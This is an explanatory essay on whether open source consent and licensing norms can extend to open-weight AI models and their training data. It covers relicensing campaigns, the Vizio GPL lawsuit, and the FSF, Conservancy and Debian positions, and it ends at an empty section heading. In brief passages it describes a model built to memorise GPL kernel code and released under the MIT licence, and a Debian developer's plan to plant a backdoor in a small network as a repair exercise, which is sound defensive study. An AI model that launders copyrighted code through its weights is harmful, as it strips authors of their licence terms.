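# Whether open-weight AI can inherit open source norms of consent and licensing

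## What open source licences and open-weight models are

The authors of open source software use a licence to let anyone run it, read its code, change it and pass it on. Since the 1980s, communities of programmers have developed rules around these licences about who has to agree, on what terms, and what happens when somebody breaks them. In the past few years, AI developers have published trained models that anyone can download, often under the same licences and sometimes described as "open source". They trained most of these models on text and code without asking the people who wrote it. The dispute is over how far the software rules apply to that material.

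### Copyright and permission

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, copyright automatically protects an original work as soon as its author fixes it in a lasting form, and it covers blog posts and computer programs as well as novels. Only the owner may then copy, adapt or distribute the work, or authorise someone else to do so. The right usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, so practically all the software in use today is still in copyright. Copyright protects expression but not ideas or methods, so a programmer may read someone's sorting routine, learn how it works and write a new one. The law also allows some copying without permission, in the United States mainly under fair use.

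Putting a work online does little to change this. Choose License's *No License*, a page of advice for programmers, warns that nobody else can safely copy, distribute or modify code that comes without a licence. An author who posts such code in a public repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, accepts terms of service that let other users view it and "fork" it (make their own copy on the site), but those terms fall well short of the permission people need to build on it. If other people contribute to the unlicensed project, even its founder needs their permission, because each contributor holds the copyright in their own part.

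A licence is the owner's permission, given in advance, and an open licence gives it to everyone. Most open licences attach conditions to the permission. The leading US case on the effect of those conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Jacobsen had published code under the Artistic License, an early open source licence. Katzer copied and modified some of the files without describing the changes or passing on the licence information. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) reported that the trial court saw at most a breach of contract, partly because the licence was "intentionally broad". The appeals court sent the case back. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, it held that the licence's restrictions were conditions on the permission itself. Someone who ignores a condition therefore has no permission and may be infringing copyright. This matters to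 authors who charge nothing, because contract damages for a free program may be very small, while a copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying.

### One small library under different terms

Suppose a programmer publishes a 200-line library (reusable code) that converts dates between calendars. A company puts it into a 50,000-line accounting program and sells the result. The company's obligations depend on the library's licence.

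Under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence, the company has almost no obligations. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences, lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, sublicense and sell the code. The one condition is that "all copies or substantial portions" include the copyright notice and the permission notice. So the company puts the author's name and the licence text in a file that ships with the product, and it can keep its own 50,000 lines secret. A company that removes the notice is acting outside the permission the licence grants.

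The same 200 lines carry far more obligations under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL, 2007). The company can do as it likes with the program while keeping it in-house. Once it "conveys" a copy to somebody else, it must license the whole combined work, all 50,200 lines, under the GPL, give each buyer the source code or a way to get it, and add no further restrictions. This is called copyleft, which the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains as a way to keep free software free, whoever changes or distributes it. Buyers get their permission directly from the original authors, so they keep it even if the company loses its own.

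The GPL also defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For a program, that means the text programmers write rather than the machine-readable file a compiler produces from it. What counts as source code for a trained model is much less clear.

Copyleft does not extend to separate programs that are merely distributed together. If the company ships the date library as a separate program on the same disc as its accounting software, the GPL treats the two as an "aggregate" and the accounting software stays under its own terms. Copyright law determines where one work ends and the next begins, and Moglen and Choudhary (2014), in *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance*, concede that US courts have given programmers hardly any guidance on this. They argue that if combining two components required the copyright owner's permission, copyleft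 covers the whole combination, regardless of the technical method used to join them.

Share-alike is similar to copyleft but is used for texts, pictures and music. Suppose the library comes with a manual under CC BY-SA, a licence from the non-profit Creative Commons that requires credit and share-alike. If the company translates the manual and publishes the translation, it must use the same licence or a compatible one. If it reprints the manual unchanged inside a larger handbook, it can license the rest of the handbook however it likes. If it only uses a translation internally, the share-alike duty doesn't apply. These outcomes follow from Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation*, which ties the duty to adaptations that somebody shares. Unlike the GPL, share-alike doesn't require anyone to hand over source code.

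No Creative Commons licence applies where an exception to copyright already allows a use, so the user may disregard the licence's conditions. The GPL also acknowledges fair use. So if a court treats the copying involved in AI training as fair use, the conditions an author attached to the work would not apply to that copying.

### From corpus to weights

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. In U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the first illustration is a formula that predicts a company's sales from its advertising spending. It has two adjustable numbers, and a first guess at them might be no better than random:

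sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000

The training data are the company's past figures. The computer compares the formula's predictions with the real sales, takes the average squared difference as its measure of error, and shifts the two numbers so that the error falls. It might end up with:

sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500

In a neural network, the kind of function behind current AI, such numbers are called weights, and there are billions of them. Developers of a language model go through the same procedure with text in place of sales figures:

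1. They gather a training corpus, much of it from the public web, and filter out junk and duplicates.
2. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number.
3. The weights start at random values, so the model's first output is meaningless.
4. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The Copyright Office takes a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training changes the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more likely after "there are few", and does the same for every other token in the passage.
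5. The computer repeats this over the whole corpus, which for recent models runs to trillions of tokens.

This stage is called pre-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in a shorter phase, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

The weights file does not list the documents used in training. Anyone who has it can run the model or train it further without seeing the corpus, just as the sales formula still works after the old accounts are shredded. But different texts would have produced different weights, and large models sometimes reproduce passages they trained on. If the date library was in a public repository, it may well have gone into several corpora, along with its copyright notice. The notice would have been a few more tokens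 to predict, and none of the five steps attaches it to what the model later writes.

### What developers publish

Users can reach a closed model only through a chat window or a paid connection. An open-weight model, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it, comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The definition does not require the training corpus. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is a typical case. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as available under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but without open information about its training. According to OECD figures cited in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available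 foundation models (large general models on which others build products) in 2025 were open-weight.

A fully open release includes more than the weights. *Instella* (2025) describes a family of models with three billion weights each, whose developers released much of what they used to build them, including data recipes, preprocessing scripts, optimisation settings and evaluation code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as models with fully public training pipelines, and says companies seldom release this much because they want to keep some competitive edge.

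Copyright is also an obstacle to sharing training data. Developers can describe a corpus's sources, proportions and filtering without distributing the text, but publishing the corpus means distributing copies of every document in it, the act copyright most plainly reserves to owners. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point out that developers who train on unlicensed text can hardly share it, and that the Pile, a well-known public corpus, has already been the target of takedown demands under US copyright law. They instead collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and released it with their code and the models they trained on it.

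Models differ from software in how their parts are licensed. A conventional program has source code and an executable file, and the GPL requires anyone who distributes the executable to make the source available too. A model has code, a training corpus and weights, each possibly under different terms. An Apache licence on the weights sets out what a downloader may do with them, but not the terms on which the developer obtained the corpus.

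### Four things "consent" can mean

Much of the argument about AI training concerns consent, but people often use the word to mean different acts. The author of the date library is again a useful example.

Suppose she put the code under the MIT licence in 2012. Her consent then takes the form of a general licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose without her knowing who they will be. Kandpal and colleagues note that most open licences extend the grant to media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised", which favours a broad reading. They also acknowledge that a rights holder who chose such a licence may not have had language models in mind. A general licence is also hard to revoke. The GPL, for example, makes its permissions irrevocable as long as the user meets the conditions.

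When an outsider submits a bug fix, many open source projects ask them to sign off on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. This certification of the code's origin protects the project and everyone downstream against stolen code, but it doesn't widen the licence or record the contributor's views on AI.

A developer seeking specific agreement to training would instead write to her, explain that it wants to train a model on the library, and get a yes or a no. Kandpal and colleagues observe that creators rarely give this kind of explicit consent.

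Developers have more often relied on people's failure to object, collecting whatever nobody has blocked. Silence is weak evidence of agreement when people don't know their work is being used for training. Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites blocking AI crawlers (the programs that collect pages for training), as awareness spread that developers were training on web data. The library's author may not have been able to block crawlers herself, since the company that hosts her repository decides which ones to turn away.

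The person whose consent counts in law may also be someone other than the writer. Under US rules, the employer owns the copyright in what an employee writes on the job, so a company can legitimately license, certify or agree on behalf of programmers who would have refused.

### The question and the main answers

Can open-weight AI projects adopt the free software rules on permission and licensing, and if so, do those rules cover the data a model learned from or only the files its developer publishes?

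Some people think the norms carry over in full, so a model should be called "open source" only if its training data are also public and freely licensed. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, calls this the ideal but is unsure whether anything less would be enough. Others apply the freedoms to code and weights but not to training data. The Open Source Initiative took roughly this position in its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, which does not require developers to release the data. A third group rejects an assumption that both sides tend to share, and argues that an open licence was never consent to training, even if everyone obeys it.

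They disagree on four points. The first is whether licence conditions legally bind the act of training, the weights or the model's outputs. The second is whether a work's terms stay on record as it passes from its author into a dataset and on into an application. The third is whether models trained only on openly licensed material perform well enough for people to use them. The fourth is whether authors can in practice give, refuse or withdraw consent. Withdrawal looks especially hard here because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

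## How free software projects get permission and enforce licences

### One patch, from author to release

Suppose a user of the date library finds that it miscounts leap years before 1582, rewrites thirty lines to fix the error and sends the author a patch. The user owns the copyright in those lines. The author can't safely put them in the next release without the user's permission, and free software projects have two established ways of getting it.

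The lighter one is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linux kernel developers introduced it in 2004, while the company SCO was suing IBM over code that IBM had allegedly put into Linux without the right to do so. The contributor adds a line to the patch's description that starts with "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and email address. That line certifies that at least one of these statements, from the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, is true:

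- (a) The contributor wrote the patch, wholly or in part, and has the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file.
- (b) The patch builds on earlier work which, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, is under a suitable open source licence, and that licence lets the contributor submit the modified version under the same terms.
- (c) Somebody who had already certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the patch directly to the contributor, who has not changed it.

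Whichever of these applies, the contributor also agrees under clause (d) that the contribution is public and that the project may keep and redistribute a record of it indefinitely, including the contributor's name and email address. Projects unrelated to the kernel use the same wording, including the email synchronisation program OfflineIMAP in its *Developer's Certificate of Origin*.

Clause (a) fits the leap-year patch if the user wrote it at home. If the user wrote it at work, the employer probably owns the thirty lines, and the right to submit them depends on the employer. A fix adapted from somebody else's MIT-licensed library would come under (b). Clause (c) covers people who pass patches along. A kernel patch usually goes through one or more maintainers before release, and each adds a sign-off, so the log shows the route it took.

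When the author merges the patch, the project's version control system stores the thirty lines with the contributor's name, the date and the sign-off. Merging does not transfer the copyright. A library with forty contributors may therefore have forty copyright owners, who have all licensed their parts on the same terms.

Nobody checks the certificate, so a contributor can sign off on code copied from a former employer, and the project will probably find out only if the employer complains. The project will then at least know who signed off on the code, when, and exactly which lines to remove.

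Some projects want more than a sign-off and use a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract that each contributor signs once, usually with the company or foundation behind the project. Unlike a sign-off, a CLA typically gives that organisation a broad licence to the contributor's work, often including the right to release it later on different terms. Some organisations have gone further and taken over the copyright. Red Hat's *Collaboration in open source license enforcement* (2018) describes a time when the Free Software Foundation owned the copyright in nearly all GPL code.

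OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, began requiring contributor licence agreements (CLAs) in the autumn of 2015, according to OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018). LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, decided against them. Chris Lattner, who started the project, argued that a CLA would make it harder to start contributing and leave contributors less certain of where they stood. The argument has some merit, since someone who signs a broad CLA agrees in advance to licence terms that nobody has written yet.

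### What it costs to ask again

A project without such agreements has to ask its contributors before changing its licence, and three projects have published detailed accounts of doing so. The VLC media player moved much of its code from the GPL to the LGPL, a weaker copyleft licence that lets proprietary programs use a library without coming under copyleft themselves. OpenSSL replaced a custom licence from the 1990s with Apache 2.0. LLVM chose Apache 2.0 with an added exception, partly because the patent wording in its old terms had kept some companies from contributing.

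All three projects started from the version control log. LLVM (2021) counted about 300,000 commits (recorded changes) made under the old terms, covering 32 million lines, from some 2,800 people or email addresses. The project wrote to ask them whether an employer might own any of the work, and their answers identified about 220 more companies to approach. OpenSSL ran scripts over its whole history to find anything that looked like an email address. Its *Licensing Update* (2017) put the number of contributors at nearly 400, but the project eventually heard from more than 600 people.

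*How to properly(?) relicense a large open source project*, by Kempf, the developer who led VLC's licence change, is the fullest account of asking contributors for consent. About a quarter of his first emails bounced, another quarter got a yes within hours or days, and half got no answer. Second and third emails raised the share who agreed to around 50%. He then tried to reach the rest by searching the web, asking older contributors, friending people on Facebook and approaching their bosses. He also lists looking up phone numbers and going to people's workplaces, under the heading "clearly bad". Many of those he reached said they didn't mind which licence applied as long as it was open source, and some were surprised to be contacted about one small commit.

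Few people refused. By March 2018 more than 98% of those who had answered OpenSSL had agreed. In OpenSSL's *Removing some code* (2017), written when about 40% had replied and fewer than a dozen had objected, the project described what it did about the objectors. It found 86 commits that named them, and 43 were left to review after it removed obvious errors and copies made for older releases. Of the 43:

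- nine only mentioned the person in a comment;
- sixteen changed configuration data that the team had since rewritten;
- seven were too small for copyright to protect, such as a corrected typo;
- one was a false match.

That left ten commits. The project deleted the code and invited volunteers to write replacements. It wrote that the objectors were "fully within their rights to say no". Nobody else had asked for removal by the time OpenSSL developers discussed the final switch.

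One refusal at VLC had a more lasting effect. In a 2013 status report, Kempf listed the modules for x264 and x265, two video encoders, as still to be relicensed "because Loren refused". *LGPL vs GPL* (Saman, 2013), a reply to the report, quotes it in full.

Contributors who did not reply were the harder problem. OpenSSL's letter about changing its licence told contributors that if they did not respond, "we will assume that you have no objection". Call For Testing, a blog about the BSD operating systems, doubted that this was legal. In *License change agreement*, a thread on OpenSSL's mailing list, one developer protested that no jurisdiction they knew of treats silence as consent. The project answered that its lawyers had advised it to do its best to reach people, who then had the chance to refuse, and that it would go through everyone who hadn't replied. A year later it was still looking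 for the people who had written 59 of more than 32,300 commits. Their average patch added 100 lines and removed 23.

VLC did not treat silence as consent. The project told contributors that it preferred a "no" to no answer, according to Kempf's *LGPL and VLC*. During the first stage, which covered about 150 developers and 80,000 lines, the project rewrote the code of anyone who did not respond, according to Techdirt. In the second stage, Kempf collected 230 agreements and left the remaining authors' code under the GPL, deleted it, rewrote it or isolated it. About 230,000 lines of modules ended up under the LGPL and 150,000 under the GPL. Kempf thought a French court would probably have let VLC's main authors relicense the last pieces anyway, as a "collective work", but he took the slower route.

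After two and a half years, LLVM had agreements covering 94% of the old lines, and most of the rest belonged to people who had contributed little. The project therefore looked for code that needed no permission. In May 2022 the LLVM Foundation's board decided to assume that copyright does not cover contributions of ten lines or fewer, a threshold that projects with CLAs often use. Developers also looked for old contributions that were no longer in the code. LLVM (2022) reported that in eight months the uncovered share had fallen from 6% to 2%, and the number of people still to reach from 808 to 421. Some of that drop probably came from the new threshold rather than from new agreements. LLVM's *Drop requirement to contribute also under the legacy license* (2024) states that more than 99% of contributions were under the new licence by May 2024, and the rest were still only under the old one.

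These efforts took years. OpenSSL's team voted in 2014 to work towards relicensing and hoped to finish by 2018, but the first release under Apache 2.0 was version 3.0 (OpenSSL, 2021). LLVM asked new contributors to license their work under both the old and the new terms until June 2024. Beyls explained in *Relicensing next step* that this had made it hard to reuse code from projects that offered only the new licence, so LLVM was losing contributions because the change was unfinished.

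Few people said no. Most of the work was in finding contributors and deciding what to do about those who never answered. Still, all of them had chosen to help the project, and it was asking them to swap one open source licence for another, so OpenSSL's 98% is a poor guide to what the same people would say if an AI developer asked to train on their code. Relicensing also gets harder as the number of contributors grows. The Linux kernel had an estimated 20,000 or more by 2020, and Kempf agreed with a reader who suggested that nobody could relicense it the way VLC had been relicensed.

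### Finding a violation and asking for a fix

People usually discover breaches of the GPL by examining a product. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which does much of this work, has an address for reports. Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, says in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit* that its dispute with the television maker Vizio began with such reports.

PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reconstructs the dispute from court papers. In March 2018 a Conservancy employee bought a Vizio smart TV. It ran Linux, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL (GPLv2), but came with no source code. In August the Conservancy wrote privately to Vizio's chief technology officer and general counsel, and the company promised the complete code by the end of the year. It delivered a first version in January 2019. The Conservancy tried to compile it, found files missing and sent back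 a detailed report. This happened six times, and according to the Conservancy's complaint none of the versions would fully compile. That fell short of the licence, because GPLv2 counts the scripts that control compilation and installation as part of the source code. In Vizio's last message, in January 2020, its representative hoped that the company's chip supplier would soon have "more substantial updates". The Conservancy wrote six more times and got no reply.

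A company that has violated a free software licence needs to know whether it can get its rights back. Under GPLv2, a violation automatically ends the violator's permission, and the licence has no provision for restoring it. According to Red Hat, this seemed reasonable while the Free Software Foundation owned nearly all the code and was the only regular enforcer. As the number of copyright holders grew, so did the risk that one of them would abuse the rule. A manufacturer that had shipped a single product without source code could, in theory, need forgiveness from every author of the software in it.

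GPLv3, released in 2007, added cure periods, which let violators regain their rights by complying. If a company receives its first notice of a violation from a copyright holder and fixes the problem within 30 days, its rights return permanently. If it stops the violation before anybody complains, its rights return provisionally and become permanent unless the holder sends a notice within the next 60 days. In 2017, many kernel developers, whose code is still under GPLv2, publicly promised to give violators the same chance.

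Beyond the legal limits set by cure periods, the *Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* advise copyright holders on how to respond to violations. Community leaders first formulated them in 2001, and Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published them in 2015. Their primary goal is to bring violators into compliance, and the Conservancy warns enforcers against becoming "overzealous or punitive". The principles also make legal action a last resort and call for flexibility in restoring rights under GPLv2 (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2015). The Open Source Initiative endorsed them, but they are not legally binding, so a copyright holder who would rather collect settlements than obtain source code can ignore them. Software Freedom Conservancy's *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* (2016) describes enforcement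 as "difficult diplomacy" and argues for following the principles.

### What the courts have said

Private letters carry more weight if the sender could win in court. The main US authority on this is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which the appeals court treated the terms of an open source licence as conditions on the permission to copy. The court relied partly on the wording of the Artistic License, which let people modify and distribute the code "provided that" they did certain things. Under California law, those words usually create a condition. The MIT licence has equivalent wording, granting permission "subject to the following conditions". The court also rejected the idea that an author who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect, citing benefits such as reputation and the improvements users send back. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

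A copyright claim belongs to the copyright holder, but most people owed source code under the GPL are customers. *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* is about whether customers can sue too. The Conservancy filed the case as the buyer of a television in a California state court in October 2021. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the software's authors that also benefits buyers.

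Vizio tried to have the case treated as a copyright matter, which would have ended it. In May 2022, federal judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court. According to PPC Land, she reasoned that copyright law does not entitle anyone to receive source code, so a duty to provide it has to come from an additional promise. She called that duty a covenant, a promise that the other side can enforce only through a contract claim.

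This is hard to reconcile with *Jacobsen*. If the duty to provide source code is only a promise, customers may be able to enforce it, but authors who sue over missing source code could lose the stronger remedies of copyright law. Staton was deciding only which court should hear the case, so her description doesn't settle the matter. Vizio pointed out that the Free Software Foundation and the Conservancy's own Bradley Kühn had both previously said that only copyright holders can enforce the GPL. The foundation's director has since backed the lawsuit.

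Back in the state court, Judge Sandy Leal refused in December 2023 to end the case in Vizio's favour. FOSS Force (2025) reported a tentative ruling two years later that Vizio had a duty to hand over the code, but the ruling did not become final. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the judge left two questions to a jury in February 2026: whether the GPL's drafters meant buyers to be able to enforce it, and whether Vizio made a direct promise through a menu on its televisions that offered source code on request. A Conservancy employee says they accepted that offer. The Conservancy would also have to show that the breach harmed it. Baker Botts expects this to be difficult for a group that wants code rather than money, although the court could order Vizio to provide the code.

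On 23 December 2025, the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, holding that GPLv2 does not require a manufacturer to let people reinstall modified code on a device and keep the device working. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the ruling. It revived an old argument, described in *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026), over whether GPLv2's source code duty extends to the keys needed to install modified software. Software Freedom Conservancy says it never claimed that devices must keep working, but maintains that users are still owed the installation scripts. GPLv3 does require manufacturers of consumer devices to supply installation information.

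The trial date has moved more than once. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that the court took a January 2026 trial off its calendar about an hour before a pretrial hearing. PPC Land later gave the start date as 10 August 2026, with a ruling expected three to six months after the trial. In early December 2026, a Software Freedom Conservancy page last updated in February still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". No verdict has appeared, so it remains undecided whether a buyer can enforce the GPL in the United States.

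### Why the system works, and where it fails

These procedures depend on being able to trace contributions, recognise copies and fix violations. A version control log links every line to a name, which let OpenSSL identify the ten commits affected by a handful of refusals. The Linux inside a television is the same program its authors wrote, so an investigator can extract it and compare it with the original. A violator can usually comply by publishing the source code, restoring a notice or writing a replacement for the library.

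This system has several weaknesses. Contact details in a project's log go out of date, and many of VLC's contributors could no longer be reached at the addresses they had used. A company that runs modified GPL software only on its own servers gives nobody a copy, so it doesn't have to share the source and outsiders have nothing to examine. Vizio seems to have depended on its chip supplier for the code it was supposed to deliver, which suggests that a company can lose the means to comply long before anyone complains. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, an author whose notice is left out loses some credit but very little money, so hardly anybody looks for missing notices, and a lawsuit would rarely be worth the expense.

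The remedy is also slow, even when the violation is plain. More than eight years have passed since the Conservancy bought that first television. The system relies heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the projects they depend on, and that pressure is weaker on a company that takes the code once and no longer needs its authors.

AI training removes most of these supports. If a developer trains a model on the date library, the log still contains the name of the person who fixed the leap years. But the weights contain no file that an investigator could compare with the original, and the developer can't delete thirty lines from them the way OpenSSL deleted ten commits.

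### Patches written by AI

Projects already have to decide what a sign-off means when a contributor used a language model to write the patch. Clause (a) of the DCO requires the contributor to have written at least part of the patch and to have the right to submit it, but a contributor usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced somebody else's code. The Linux kernel's documentation on coding assistants allows such patches if a person reviews the code, checks that its licensing is compatible with the kernel's and adds their own sign-off. The AI tool may not sign off, because only a human can certify the DCO. The patch should also name the model in an "Assisted-by" line. In June 2025, the developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, decided to decline any contribution that they believe contains or derives from AI-generated material, because they consider the copyright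 and licence status of model output too unsettled for anyone to certify it under the DCO. Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging, as long as none of its output ends up in the patch.

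## The view that the norms carry over in full, training data included

Mo Zhou, a developer of the volunteer-built operating system Debian, argued in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) that users of a language model have no freedom without its training data. If a free software program starts showing pop-up advertisements, anyone can find the code that opens the window, delete it and rebuild the program. But if a language model starts putting advertisements into its answers and its developer has kept the training data secret, in Zhou's view, nobody outside the company could trace the cause and produce a clean version, even if the weights carried an open source licence.

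People who hold this view want the free software rules to apply to AI in full. They consider a model open only if its developer also releases the training data on terms that let others use, change and share it.

### From source code to training data

The argument has four steps:

1. Users should be able to study and change their software and pass on the changed versions. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) counts these among its four freedoms, along with running a program for any purpose and sharing copies.
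2. To do that they need the source code, which the GPL defines as the preferred form for modifying a program.
3. For a trained model, the preferred form includes the training data, as well as the code and settings used in training.
4. A model without its data is therefore like a program without its source code, and is not free.

Free software developers have agreed about source code for decades, so the dispute is over whether training data count as a model's source. In a forum thread on *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition*, one participant called a model without its data "the AI equivalent of freeware distributed without source code". Freeware costs nothing, but users can't inspect or change it.

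On this view, the data also need open terms, because letting people read a corpus without copying it would not give them the freedom to pass on changed versions. Someone who removes the advertisements from the corpus and retrains the model would have to publish the cleaned corpus alongside it, which means distributing other people's documents. That is legally safe everywhere only if the documents are openly licensed or free of copyright.

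There are several arguments for treating training data as source. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Zhou's draft policy for Debian, gives the example of a program that helps moderate a website. The model inside it looks like data, but it determines which comments stay up, and nobody can work out how by reading the numbers. A participant in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* pointed out that most of the work on many models goes into collecting and curating a dataset. Outsiders can't help with that work if they can't see the dataset. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that without the data, outside researchers can't verify a developer's safety claims or fully explain how the model behaves.

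Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, traces the problem to an assumption behind the GPL. Copyleft works because a compiler turns known source code into a known program, so anyone with the source can rebuild the program and check it. A model depends on its training code, data, settings, random numbers, software tools and hardware. Someone with only the weights can't rebuild the model or check that the developer trained it as described.

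The licence on a model's weights can hide what the weights contain. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum described training a model with five million weights to memorise and reproduce the 1994 version of the Linux kernel. The kernel is under the GPL, but the participant released the weights under the MIT licence and noted that the result met the draft definition of open source AI at the time. This is an extreme case because the participant designed the model to memorise, whereas large models reproduce only some of their training data. But a rule based only on the weights' licence would have allowed the whole kernel to be released under MIT.

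### The Free Software Foundation: free, or merely justified

In October 2024, the FSF published a preliminary statement, which its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) presented as consistent with the foundation's definition of free software. According to FOSS Force, the FSF won't call a machine learning application free unless all its training data and the related scripts respect the four freedoms.

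The FSF treats whether it is right to use an application as a separate question from whether the application is free. Under the FSF conditions that FOSS Force quotes, using a nonfree application can be "just" only if its software components are free and users receive it in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both.

The FSF's licensing manager and executive director explained its reasoning in a talk at FOSDEM, a free software conference (FSF, 2025). They said that users can't fully exercise their freedoms without the training data. They didn't accept further training of a finished model as a substitute for the data, because as far as they knew it couldn't remove a bias the model had already learned. They also objected to designing the criteria around large language models. Many machine learning systems are much smaller, with datasets that people can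 manage, and the speakers feared that an exception for language models would lower the standard for everything else.

An audience member raised the hardest case, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. It has to learn from such images, and nobody should publish them. The speakers' slides already included a similar question about systems that need private data. They were considering whether using a nonfree system might be morally justifiable in such cases, but they would not call it "almost free". The foundation had not finished its criteria and had set no deadline. In April 2026 it was still asking for training data. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its list of what users need to control their own computing, which includes "complete training inputs".

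### The Conservancy's ideal and its advice

The Software Freedom Conservancy set up a committee in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. The committee started with copyleft and went on to describe an ideal system. The Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) sums up that ideal as "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout", where FOSS means free and open source software. The developers of such a system identify all the training data and make them freely available online under a free licence. The code, settings and weights are free too. When the system repeats a passage from its training data, it notifies the user and helps to add the right licence notice.

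The committee went further than free software usually does by wanting people to use the system only to write free software. The GPL has no such rule, and programmers compile proprietary programs with free compilers every day. If a licence enforced the committee's condition, the system would fail the FSF's test for free software, which requires the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The committee didn't intend its statement as a definition, and it acknowledged that the public could not reproduce any system then available.

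By November 2025 the Software Freedom Conservancy had concluded that bans and zero-tolerance policies were no longer enough by themselves, according to its *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026). In June 2026 it published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which advises people who contribute to free software with AI tools, most of which are proprietary. There the Conservancy calls the 2024 ideal a "(currently) Impossible Dream" and urges people with the right skills to work towards it. In the meantime it accepts proprietary AI tools as a "strategic compromise" where they can greatly speed up work on free software. It also supports people who refuse to use them and projects that ban them.

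The Conservancy advises contributors of AI-written patches to name the system and version they used, keep a log of their prompts, and archive the log as if it were part of the patch's source code. It also recommends "Copyleft Everything", which means putting generated work under a copyleft licence while the courts decide its status. It regards the licensing duties that come from training as undecided, and warns against concluding that AI tools have already ruined copyleft.

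Kühn, the Conservancy's policy fellow, had expressed similar caution in 2024. He compared training to a very lossy compression of data into a table of numbers, and found the relation between a model and its data philosophically much harder than that between a program and its source. He expected it to take at least a decade to work out where the line should be. He also objected that the Open Source Initiative had drafted its definition without the painters, novelists and musicians whose work goes into training sets. That objection also applies to the stricter view, since programmers wrote most of it.

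### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian is influential on this question because its Free Software Guidelines, which determine what may go into the main section of its archive, were the basis for the Open Source Initiative's original definition of open source. According to *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a message on Debian's mailing list, many other distributions apply free software rules only to executable code and accept data, such as game artwork, that Debian would classify as non-free. Even within Debian, Stefano Zacchiroli described non-open data as "less nasty" than non-free code.

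After a discussion in 2018, Zhou drafted an unofficial policy on machine learning that used the name "ToxicCandy" for a model with an open licence and hidden training data. In April 2025 Zhou proposed a general resolution, which puts a question to a vote of all Debian's developers, and eight developers seconded it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have kept models released "without original training data or program" out of the main section. It did not address whether they could go into the non-free section.

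Debian's discussion soon turned to practical problems. In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), one developer asked how many models already in the main section would have to be removed. A supporter, writing in *General Resolution* (2025), said a main objection was the difficulty and cost of hosting the raw data. Developers also disagreed about whether the data had to be in Debian's own archive or could be public somewhere else.

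Thorsten Glaser proposed a stricter rule in his *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025). It would have required every model to honour the licences of all the works used in training, and would have barred models that failed to do so even from Debian's non-free section. It also treated a generative model's output as a derivative work of its training data.

Zhou withdrew the resolution in May 2025, before a vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou wrote that the community was "underprepared", that people with other views had needed more time to write alternatives, and that nobody knew which packages the rule would affect. Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain models, and to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. People who regarded weights as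 the preferred form could then try to repair the network by editing its numbers.

Debian's August 2026 vote on AI was about whether contributors may use language models in their own work. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports the result in its title. The developers did not decide whether a model without its data can count as free software.

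### A licence triggered by training

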